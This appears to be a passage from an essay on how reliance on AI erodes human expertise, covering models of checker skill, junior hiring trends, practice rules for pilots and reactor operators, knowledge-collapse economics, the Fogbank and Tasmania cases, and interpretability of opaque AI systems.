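The organisation with the strongest checker gives up all routine practice and keeps only a little training. It catches 99.3% of errors in normal operation. But when the checker fails after working well for a long time, its staff catch 21.5%, not much better than the 12.6% people with no special training would catch. In the same situation, the organisation with the weakest checker still catches 75.0%.

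Most of that difference soon disappears. The organisation starts retraining its staff as soon as the checker fails, and after ten periods it is only about 6 points behind. How reassuring this is depends on the length of a period, which Gan and Gan do not specify. If a period is a month, the staff recover most of their skill within a year, but if it is a year, the grid has a weak check for much of a decade. Gan and Gan also assume that new training takes effect in the next period, which is optimistic for a job that takes years to learn.

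The organisation with the strongest checker has not made a mistake, at least by its own standard. Over a long period of normal running and interruptions, it misses 8.8% of errors on average, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. It misses more during interruptions (41.3% against 23.0%), but these are fairly rare, and it does much better the rest of the time. A regulator who forced it to go back to the weakest checker would cause more errors to be missed overall.

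That comparison assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. But a software update might disable the checker and introduce new errors at the same time. On these figures, the strongest checker would lose its advantage if about 40% of all errors, instead of 20%, occurred during interruptions and the organisations did not change their training to prepare.

The simulated organisations also pay for all the harm they cause, which real ones rarely do. A grid operator would probably not have to compensate everyone who lost work, property or relatives in a months-long blackout. When Gan and Gan make the organisation with the middle checker pay for only 30% of the harm, it keeps less than a quarter as much skill and catches 23% of errors at the start of an interruption, down from 50%. If it paid for less than about 3%, it would never invest in skill.

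### Retraining and minimum standards

An operator that promises to retrain its managers if the checker fails also needs them to have spare skill, as Gan and Gan show with a separate example. Suppose staff need a skill level of 1 to catch enough errors, they lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. They have to get through the first four periods of the interruption with the skill they already have. If they start at exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729.

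To still have a skill level of 1 in the fourth period, they must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372. In general, if a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods, the starting level must be the required level divided by q^(L−1). If training took ten periods, they would have to start with about 2.6. The organisation needs less spare skill if some trainees are already close to finishing, or if checking by hand during the interruption keeps people in practice.

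A regulator could require this reserve by setting a minimum standard, for example that staff can catch at least half of the errors whenever the checker is down. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the standard costs nothing extra with the weakest and middle checkers, because those organisations already keep enough skill. With the strongest checker, it raises the organisation's costs by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period. That is still a third less than the 1.203 an organisation pays with the middle checker, so in this example society could have the better checker and a decent reserve of skill while the organisation still saved money.

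A stricter standard would cost more. To catch 90% of errors without the checker, the organisation with the middle checker would need about 3.4 times the skill it keeps. An organisation that pays for only part of the harm would also have more reason to resist any standard, since it gets less of the benefit.

An organisation has easier ways to get through an interruption than keeping more skill in reserve. If staff with the strongest checker wrongly rejected 20% of good proposals instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors when the checker failed, up from 21.5%, with no extra skill. The organisation could also use a second checker or postpone decisions. The grid's operator could probably freeze its protection settings for a week with little harm, but it couldn't stop balancing supply and demand for that long, so it would need a larger reserve of skill for balancing.

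### When the junior jobs disappear

Gan and Gan's organisation can always rebuild its staff's skill by paying for more training. An entire industry might find that harder if it had stopped creating the jobs in which people used to learn. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy where this happens. They compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result:

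Cost to automate = H ÷ (C × D)

Cost to verify = w × t ÷ S

H is how much information the task requires, C is computing power and D is the stock of knowledge available to AI. More computing power or knowledge makes automation cheaper. In the cost to verify, w is the wage of an expert, t is how long a mistake takes to become apparent, and S is human experience. A mistake in code might show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment might take years to show. Experienced people can often spot a mistake before it becomes apparent, but their wages may rise faster than the speed at which they check.

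Firms use AI for a task when it costs less than a person, but they can verify the result only if checking it fits their budget. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably. If AI could do 70% of tasks and people could verify 50%, the gap would be 20 points. But some of the tasks people could verify might be ones AI can't do affordably, so between 20% and 50% of all tasks could be affordable to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms that do not pay for the harm from mistakes have a reason to automate those tasks anyway.

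Experience comes partly from the routine work that AI takes over. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop", and a simplified version of their equation is

Change in experience = routine work + simulated practice − d × experience

where d is the rate at which experience is lost. Without simulated practice, an industry that halves its routine human work eventually ends up with half as much experience. If wages and everything else stay the same, verification then costs twice as much. No firm has to want this outcome. Each one saves money by hiring fewer juniors, and it can hope to recruit experienced people from elsewhere when it needs them.

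The remaining experts may speed up this decline, because their corrections and reviews become training data that helps AI do more of their work. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". An expert who refused to supply the data would lose income now, and competitors would probably supply it anyway.

Simulated practice could replace the lost work, if someone pays for it and it is realistic enough. The simplified equation counts an hour in a simulator as equal to an hour on the job, but a fuller version allows it to count for less. Catalini and colleagues warn that simulation can bring people up to the current limits of knowledge but not beyond, because AI can already do any task that engineers can simulate perfectly. Simulators can still help maintain human checkers, because a grid manager can benefit from practising a job that AI does better if the aim is to be ready when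 the AI fails.

### Does checking have to stay expensive?

Catalini and colleagues describe the measurability gap as "structurally destined to widen". That conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that computing power grows without limit while the time it takes to discover a mistake stays the same. If engineers shortened that time as fast as automation became cheaper, the gap might not widen. Catalini and colleagues accept this and recommend better monitoring tools, audit records and liability rules that would make firms spend more on checking.

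They also accept that some work is much easier to check than to do. People can confirm that a mathematical proof is correct without working out how AI found it. A protection setting is partly like this, since engineers can test it in a simulator. But the simulator will miss any danger that nobody has included in it, which may not become apparent until a heatwave. Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI checkers can make up for what such tests miss, because the checkers may share the blind spots of the AI they check.

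The supply of human checkers can grow quickly. Gan and Gan cite ICLR, a large machine learning conference, where submissions rose by about 60% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled in the same year, after the conference began requiring reciprocal reviewing. But the number of area chairs, who weigh up the reviews and help make the decisions, rose by only 32%, so each had more papers to handle. A rule can add reviewers within a year, but people take longer to gain experience. These figures also don't measure how good the new reviewers were.

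### What has happened to entry-level hiring

Hiring data can show whether the junior jobs are disappearing, though they cannot measure the cost of checking. The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses the payroll records of several million US workers. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

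Several details fit the Missing Junior Loop. The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young workers, rather than from more young workers leaving or losing their jobs. It was largest where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where AI mostly assists workers, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced people.

Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study by Iscenko and Millet that found junior and senior job adverts in exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) suggests that higher interest rates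 and a post-pandemic correction contributed to the early decline.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The gap also remains when they account for remote work, which other researchers favour as an explanation. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) summarises several of the less alarming studies. In one, covering 110 economies, job adverts fell in occupations exposed to AI, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. Another, on Germany, found no statistically significant link between AI exposure and young people's employment after accounting for remote work and the recession.

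A shortage of junior jobs caused by a recession should end when the economy recovers, but if firms have stopped hiring juniors because AI does their work, the jobs may not come back. The evidence for an employment gap among young American workers is fairly good, but the evidence that AI explains most of it is much weaker.

Some firms do say that AI is the reason. People Matters' *Anthropic’s junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%* describes an internal study at the AI company, where about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers reported hiring less because of AI. Anthropic's total technical hiring rose, but it would have had to triple for the number of junior hires to stay the same.

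Firms that build AI or use it heavily are not typical, however. Financial Express' *A brutal 11% plunge* reports on a working paper by Kim and Koning, who found that entry-level staff make up 19% of the workforce at startups built around AI and 30% at other startups. After they accounted for the firms' industries and ages, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to about four.

If checking were becoming the main constraint on what firms can do, they might want more experienced people. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed that fit this prediction. In May 2026, US adverts for senior jobs were up 14.7% on the year before, while adverts for entry-level jobs were down 7.5%. Workers with more than ten years' experience were also the largest group applying for entry-level jobs, so some of the remaining posts may not go to people who are learning.

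Rost and Stephany surveyed German managers at 1,435 firms in the summer of 2026. They had predicted that managers would expect AI to increase their hiring of experienced workers, but the managers expected it to reduce their hiring of both experienced and entry-level workers, especially entry-level ones. This counts somewhat against the idea that experienced checkers are becoming the scarce resource. But these are expectations, not actual hiring decisions, and Catalini and colleagues could reply that firms plan to go without checks. Hiring data alone can't show whether a firm finds checking cheap or skips it.

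Rost and Stephany also ran an experiment in the same survey. They asked a randomly chosen group of managers to imagine needing extra capacity for standardised tasks, and the rest to imagine needing it for tasks that require judgement. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also considered human oversight slightly more important, by 0.15 points.

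Firms might keep hiring juniors but give them harder work from the start. It is unclear whether those juniors would become good checkers. Judging difficult cases may teach them more than routine work would have, or they may struggle because they never learned the basics.

Even a large fall in junior hiring would threaten some important systems more than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues individually examine occupations including software development and customer service. A shortage of experienced programmers in 2040 could be dangerous because so many other systems run on software, but a shortage of experienced customer service agents probably would not be. None of these studies measures how many people are learning to calculate protection settings, and the loss of a few hundred trainees in a small specialist field would hardly show up in national employment figures.

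### Rules that require practice

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation set minimum levels of practice rather than leaving the amount entirely to employers. Under the US rules that Gan and Gan describe, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in that role every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Operators also take a practical test every year and practise responding to specified emergencies, using a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

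The reactor rules are stronger because they test people and also count their hours. A pilot can meet the 90-day rule while leaving the autopilot on for most of every flight. The rule therefore does little to maintain the mental skills that pilots struggled with in the study by Casner and colleagues.

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give their pilots more chances to fly by hand. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2016) concluded that the FAA had no way of knowing how often pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but there was no industry-wide analysis to confirm this.

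The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines. Only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged pilots from flying by hand in normal conditions. One of the latter two told pilots to restrict hand-flying to "low-threat" environments, but its senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. None of the initial simulator programmes that the auditors reviewed specified how much time pilots should spend on manual flying.

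Tests did not necessarily fill the gap. One pilot who examined others on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a mistake while being graded. Pilots' own reports were not much help either. The audit describes a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When the pilots had to fly with only basic instruments, the group's average scores were below the FAA's standard on manoeuvres from take-offs to holding patterns.

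According to the audit, automation contributed to the country's impressive safety record, much as the strongest checker in Gan and Gan's model reduces the average number of missed errors. The audit's concern was whether pilots could cope when the automation failed, and neither the FAA nor most of the airlines had collected the information needed to find out.

The FAA agreed that it should develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual practice. It said its 2013 training rule already dealt with the problem by requiring pilots to practise manual arrivals and departures and recovery from stalls. Airlines did not have to comply with that part of the rule for almost three more years. The auditors left their recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough.

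## How a society's shared knowledge can shrink or grow

An airline whose pilots are out of practice can send them to an instructor, and a grid operator whose managers can no longer judge a protection setting can hire an engineer from another company or ask a university for help. Both rely on knowledge that they did not pay to create and do little to maintain. If most organisations let their own ability decline at the same time, this shared knowledge might shrink too, and they could find nobody left to hire.

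People often call the loss of shared knowledge "knowledge collapse", but the phrase has more than one meaning. In 2024, *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* used it to mean a narrowing of what people know. AI models tend to give answers near the centre of their training data, so people who rely on them may lose touch with less common ideas. The other meaning, which matters more here, is that people stop learning because AI gives them good advice.

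### How good advice could drain the common stock

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) modelled this second kind of collapse mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They assume that a good decision requires two types of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how faults spread through a power network, is useful to everyone in a field. Context-specific knowledge, such as how much current a particular line will carry on the hottest day of the year, is about the decision at hand.

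An engineer who works out a protection setting by hand learns about that particular network and about networks in general. The engineer benefits personally from getting the setting right, but some of the general knowledge reaches colleagues, manuals and technical standards, where other people can use it. Each engineer contributes so little to this shared knowledge that they have no selfish reason to take it into account. When AI supplies a good setting, the engineer has less reason to do the work, and other people lose the general knowledge it would have produced.

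Leaving out some constants, the value of a decision in the model is

Value = G(X) × [a + b × G(Y)] − cost of effort

X is how precisely people know the general facts, and Y is how precisely they know their own situation. G converts precision into the chance that an estimate is close enough to be useful. The value of general knowledge by itself is a, and the extra value of having both kinds is b. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people can't use context-specific knowledge without general knowledge, so it has no value by itself. For example, a doctor who has carefully recorded a patient's symptoms may still be unable to treat the disease without understanding it.

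Knowledge of one's own situation has three sources:

Y = background knowledge + own effort + AI accuracy

More accurate AI raises Y, so decisions improve immediately. But each extra unit of precision is worth less than the last, so better AI also makes people's own effort less worthwhile. General knowledge makes that effort more worthwhile. The more people know about networks in general, the more they gain from studying their own.

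The last equation describes how the common stock changes from one period to the next:

Next period's X = 1 ÷ [D + 1 ÷ (X + N × effort)]

N is the number of people who pool what they learn, and D is how quickly changes in the world make old knowledge out of date. Suppose D is 0.1 and the stock of shared knowledge is 5. With no new learning, the stock falls to about 3.3 after one period and 2.5 after two. To keep it at 5, people must together add 5 units of learning every period.

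### When the stock falls to zero

A society's stock of shared knowledge can settle at a high level, where new learning replaces whatever goes out of date. It can also settle at zero, where people have so little general knowledge that studying their own situation is pointless, so nobody learns anything. Whether a society can fall from the high level to zero depends mostly on how sharply people cut their effort when learning becomes less rewarding, which economists call the elasticity of effort. Halving the reward halves effort if the elasticity is 1, but cuts it to a sixteenth if the elasticity is 4.

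In the model, the critical elasticity is 4 because when a small stock of knowledge shrinks tenfold, the learning needed to maintain it falls about a hundredfold. With D at 0.1, for example, people must add about 0.11 units a period to maintain a stock of 1, but only about 0.001 to maintain a stock of 0.1. The amount people learn also falls, because the reward for learning depends on general knowledge. For the same tenfold shrinkage, it falls tenfold if the elasticity is 2, a hundredfold if it is 4 and a thousandfold if it is 6. Above 4, learning falls faster than the amount needed, so a small stock shrinks to nothing.

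| Elasticity of effort | AI accuracy | Where the stock ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any level | At one positive level, which is lower when AI is more accurate |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | High or zero, depending on how much people know at the start |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Zero, however much people know at the start |

In the middle row, a society above a tipping point keeps a high level of knowledge, while one below it loses its knowledge. As AI improves, the tipping point rises and the high level falls, until they meet at the accuracy threshold and the high level disappears. A society could therefore lose a modest amount of knowledge with each improvement in AI, then lose the rest once AI passes the threshold.

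An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means that people would cut their effort by about a third if the reward for learning fell by 10%. Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure the elasticity, so nobody knows whether people would respond this strongly. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) makes this omission central to its critique. The elasticity probably varies a lot between fields. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and can be held legally liable, while someone choosing a pension may be happy never to think about it again. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary of the model, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), AI would erode collective knowledge in professions with mandatory training but not eliminate it.

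In the model, pooling more of what people learn always helps, because the same effort then benefits more people. It also raises the accuracy threshold, but slowly. In very large communities with an elasticity of 5, a tenfold increase in pooling raises the threshold by about 0.9 units of precision, roughly the difference between an AI whose answers are close enough 68% of the time and one whose answers are close enough 83% of the time.

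AI could do some of the pooling, but how it does so matters. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. In the model, separate systems trained on local or specialist information reliably improve learning, but replacing them all with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

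### Should a regulator make AI less accurate?

If AI that is too accurate destroys knowledge, a regulator could make it less accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues work out the best way to do this when the elasticity is above 4. The regulator first suppresses all AI recommendations until people have rebuilt the stock of knowledge above the tipping point. It then allows recommendations again but permanently limits their accuracy by adding random noise. A society can skip the first phase if it already knows enough, and the noise if its AI is not yet too accurate. In very large communities with an elasticity of 5, the ideal accuracy is about five-sixths of the collapse threshold.

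This calculation includes only average welfare over the indefinite future, so a temporary ban on AI advice does not count as a loss however long it lasts, though the people living through it might object. Kallel and El Louadi add that no developer has an incentive to make its product worse, and that restraint by one company or country would mostly shift business to its competitors. They think rules for particular professions are more realistic.

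For something like a power grid, adding noise is a bad idea even if a regulator could enforce it. Deliberately inaccurate protection settings would cause some of the failures that the engineers are supposed to prevent. Rules that require practice, like those for reactor operators, correspond to a minimum level of effort in the model. They keep people learning without making the AI's advice worse.

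The argument for limiting accuracy also depends on people having to interpret the AI's advice. In the model, once people lose their general knowledge, they can no longer use the advice, so it becomes worthless. But an AI that sets a grid's protection settings directly does not need a manager who understands power engineering, at least while it is working properly. The harm would come later, when the AI made a serious mistake. So the model gives a reason to expect shared knowledge of AI-run systems to shrink, but its estimate of everyday harm applies better to AI that advises people than to AI that acts for them.

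### What if AI adds knowledge of its own?

The basic model assumes that only people produce general knowledge, and Kallel and El Louadi consider this its most vulnerable assumption. They cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are now available to every biologist. They also point out that AI might help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so that the same effort adds more to shared knowledge.

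Acemoglu and colleagues consider both possibilities. They extend the model to include "synthetic data", which here means new information that AI produces without human effort. The easiest places to produce it are games, formal proofs and other areas where a computer can check the answer. If AI adds S units each period, the equation becomes

Next period's X = 1 ÷ [D + 1 ÷ (X + N × effort + S)]

The stock of knowledge can no longer fall to zero, because S keeps adding to it even if nobody studies. A larger S preserves more knowledge. With D at 0.1 and no human effort, an S of 0.11 keeps the stock at about 1, while keeping it at 5 requires an S of 5. For any given S, more accurate advice still leads to less knowledge.

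But the technical progress that makes AI's advice more accurate might also increase S. If S grew quickly enough, better AI would leave people knowing more. Acemoglu and colleagues find something similar when AI improves pooling. The stock of knowledge still vanishes as AI becomes extremely accurate, but only if pooling improves slowly enough.

S counts only discoveries that people absorb, because X measures what people know. People can't use a result to judge a new situation if none of them understands it. A large collection of correct AI-written proofs would add little to X until mathematicians understood them.

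### Teachers and specialists

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in the model are all identical, live for one period, and learn only to improve their own decisions. Real societies have older people who pass on what they know. Robbins draws on anthropologists' work on grandmothers, who help younger relatives survive after their own childbearing years are long over. Experienced doctors and engineers play a similar role when they teach and set standards, and cheap AI advice does not remove their reason to do so.

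Robbins notes that a steady contribution from such people has the same effect in the equation as S. Even a small contribution would keep the stock from falling to zero. But these people all start as novices, so their contribution would eventually fade if industries stopped hiring juniors.

Even when a society has a generation of teachers, novices may not learn from the best ones. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models an economy where each novice works for one expert and picks up that expert's skills. When AI takes over routine tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. The novices they no longer hire go to work for less skilled experts, who can now afford them. Output rises immediately, and total entry-level employment need not fall, but the best methods spread more slowly, so later growth may be lower. Novices can't solve this by paying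 the best experts to take them on, because they have no savings and can't borrow against their future skills.

In Ide's model, AI could instead spread the best experts' skills faster if it saved them enough time to supervise more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the gloomier case better, but nobody has yet tracked whom displaced novices end up working for. Even in the gloomier case, the result is slower growth rather than collapse.

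Specialists who learn for reasons other than solving a practical problem are a better answer to the model than older teachers are. A researcher may study how faults spread out of interest or to get tenure, without having a protection setting to work out. General knowledge is easy to share, so a few hundred such people could maintain much of it for an entire industry, though they would still need successors and somebody to pay them. The economist Fetzer argues in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop* that markets already reward private predictions much better than checking, replication and public reasoning. If that is right, societies should pay people directly to maintain shared knowledge, even without AI.

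These objections rule out the total collapse in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, since any steady source of knowledge prevents it, but the tipping point might remain. If teachers, specialists or AI contribute only a little, the lowest level of knowledge would be above zero but low, and a society could still fall to it suddenly from the high level. The most robust result is that people will collectively know less if AI advice replaces work that used to teach them something and nothing else makes up for it. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a model by Collins and colleagues that points the same way. In it, people choose between their own effort and an AI that becomes less useful as more people rely on it, and they can end up worse off than before AI existed.

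Some evidence suggests that people are sharing less knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. The number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT came out, compared with similar platforms and with regions where access to it was restricted. In *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026) fitted a model to Wikipedia's growth before and after ChatGPT and estimated that AI additions had risen while human additions had fallen.

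These figures measure contributions to two websites, not what people know. Programmers may be doing the same thinking in private chats, where neither researchers nor other programmers can see it. They may also have stopped asking questions that the site had already answered, which would reduce shared knowledge very little.

### Nuclear weapons and the Fogbank problem

Nuclear weapons are a hard test of whether experts can lose important knowledge, because governments that own them have strong reasons to preserve it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections. They concluded that designing a bomb requires a good deal of tacit knowledge, meaning skills and judgement that people can't fully write down.

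The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had underestimated how much engineering it would require. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems.

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons and no new designers learned from the old ones, the weapons would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense. The physics would still be in textbooks, and people would know that a bomb was possible, which the first designers did not know. Building one again would partly be reinvention, but it would still be possible.

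The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that American weapons laboratories were building an archive of their know-how because scientists at Los Alamos also feared that without it the country might be unable to maintain its weapons in 10 or 20 years.

Part of that fear came true with Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76 warhead. The United States made it in the 1980s, then closed the factory and dismantled nearly all of it. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. According to a 2009 report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". It had kept few records, and almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left.

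The NNSA noticed the gap before it tried to restart production, and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new factory early, practise in a surviving pilot plant and develop a substitute. But the factory opened about a year late, the NNSA did not use the pilot plant as planned, and it put off developing the substitute until late in the programme. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* describes how engineers found a tentative process in March 2007, but the material had problems in final tests. A high-priority effort that September also failed. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008, and the NNSA spent $69 million on the problem.

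Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* points to an account in a Los Alamos journal, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009). Fogbank needed an impurity that the original factory had left in one of the ingredients, and the new factory was removing it. The people who first made Fogbank had succeeded without knowing that the impurity mattered, so better records or a phone call to a retired engineer might not have helped recover this part of the "lost knowledge."

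The NNSA denies that it forgot anything. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it says that retirements complicated the job but that any new production line for such a material would have had difficulties. It had been producing Fogbank successfully since spring 2008 and considered the new material at least as good as the old. The Center reads GAO's report as evidence of terrible management, not missing expertise.

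Both explanations are probably right. The loss of staff and records made Fogbank hard to produce, and poor management turned a difficulty that the NNSA had foreseen into a year's delay. The recovery is reassuring because engineers worked out something that no living person could have told them. But a country with no electricity would have a much harder time than those engineers, who had money, laboratories, a clear test of success, and old warheads still in service while they worked.

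Some supporters of disarmament want the loss of weapons knowledge to be permanent. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons programme for good, along with removing the materials, closing the institutions and changing what people think the weapons are for. Even a government that wants to lose the capability has to do more than let skills fade, which suggests that lost skills alone seldom make a loss irreversible.

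### Tasmania

The best-known claim that an entire society lost complex skills is about Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists noticed the apparent loss by comparing older and newer sites. Bone tools became rarer and then disappeared, and so did signs of eating fish. As far as anyone can tell, Tasmanians had not resumed making bone tools by the time the British colonised the island in 1803.

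The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners get lucky or have a good idea and surpass it. A large population has more of these lucky learners, so its skills improve. In a small population there may be too few to make up for everyone else's mistakes. The average change in skill per generation is

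Change = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far the typical copy falls short, β is how much copies vary, and N is the number of learners. Skill grows only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is 7 times β, the population needs about 616 learners. For a harder skill, where α is 9 times β, it needs about 4,550. Isolation could therefore cost a society its hardest skills while leaving the simpler ones intact.

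Critics doubt that this is what happened. Dwight Read, in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), argued that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on environment than on population size, and that the Tasmanians' technology met their needs. If they stopped making bone tools because they no longer needed them, that was a change of habits, not a failure to learn. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), argued more broadly that the archaeological evidence does not support such models and that some of the models' assumptions are unrealistic.

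Tasmania is therefore a weak precedent even if Henrich was right, because the Tasmanians had no writing and no contact with outsiders who still had the skills. Henrich's equation is more useful as a warning about small specialist fields. Some parts of power engineering may have only a few hundred experts in the world. Where those experts learn mainly by watching one another, losing half of them could do disproportionate damage.

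### When AI teaches people

Nettasinghe and Zhao's model includes a possibility that Acemoglu and colleagues' basic model leaves out, which is that AI's answers can teach people. Human skill in their model changes according to

Change in skill = learning from the archive + learning from AI − forgetting

The archive is the shared body of writing that both people and AI learn from. Accurate AI answers raise human skill, limited by how many explanations people can absorb, and as people become more skilled, they contribute more to the archive. The same loop can shrink shared knowledge if poor AI output dilutes the archive and people and AI both learn from the result.

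The game of Go is an unusually good place to study how people learn from AI. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players, and professionals later got access to similar programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), used a strong Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The professionals' decisions improved markedly after superhuman AI arrived. They also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and those new moves became better.

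Part of this improvement could come from players memorising the openings the AI plays most, without understanding them. Choi, Kang and colleagues, in *How does AI improve human decision-making?* (2025), found that the improvement was largest early in the game, where memorised moves help most, though players are also usually most uncertain then. But Shin and colleagues found that players also departed more often from previously seen play, which hints that they were doing more than repeating memorised moves.

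Chess provides a more direct test of whether AI can teach people ideas it discovered by itself. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns corresponding to strategic concepts. They kept the concepts that another program could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that depended on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and attempted new positions of the same kind.

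All four players did better the second time. The study had few players and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles. It is still decent evidence that people can learn new ideas that a system discovered, if researchers make the effort to extract them in a form people can study.

Tournament rules forbid Go and chess players from consulting an AI during a game, so they have an incentive to learn from it beforehand, and better AI advice makes studying more worthwhile. The grid's managers may lack this incentive. A grid operator could create a similar one by counting managers' results on tests taken without AI towards promotion.

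## How AI-run systems become harder to understand

A grid manager who passes every test without AI help can still fall behind, because the tests cover the grid as it was when they were written. If the AI redesigns the protection scheme every few weeks, people have to keep learning just to understand the grid as well as they did before.

Simple arithmetic gives a sense of the problem. Suppose that each month the grid's engineers learn a share s of whatever they do not yet understand about the system, while changes make a share c of what they do understand out of date. The share they understand eventually settles at

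Share understood = s ÷ (s + c)

If s is 5% and c is 1%, the engineers end up understanding about 83% of the system. If changes come twelve times as fast and the engineers learn no faster, they end up understanding about 29%, though they are as skilled as ever. This is a simplification, because a thousand changes might not affect the important parts, and AI can help people learn faster.

The clearest recent case for concern is *A narrowing window to understand AI*, a June 2026 editorial in *Science* by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) quotes their warning that people may come to depend on systems they can "neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, Horvitz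 and West think even partial understanding is useful, especially if it helps people catch risks before it is too late to undo them. They do not expect anyone to understand every parameter or line of code. But much of the editorial is a forecast, so it needs checking against what AI developers and their customers have reported.

### Models that their developers cannot read

Engineers write the program that trains an AI model, but training sets the billions of unlabeled numbers that determine what the model does. *Can We Break Open AI’s Black Box?*, from a Shanghai University of Finance and Economics newsletter, gives the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures. Biologists can use its predictions but have no easy way to find out what it learned about how proteins evolved.

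Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside such models. Researchers look for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the output changes as expected. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic described a small set of internal representations in language models that works somewhat like a shared workspace. A model can put the contents of this workspace into words and use them in deliberate reasoning. If the researchers are right, people monitoring a model have a good place to look, but they could still miss anything the model does outside the workspace.

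Researchers have no accepted measure of how much of a model's behaviour these methods explain. As a rough indication, an Anthropic team tried in 2025 to trace how a model reached its answers and got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of its prompts. Even those explanations covered only part of the model's calculations. Methods have improved since then, but results for short prompts are weak evidence of how well they would explain an agent that works for hours.

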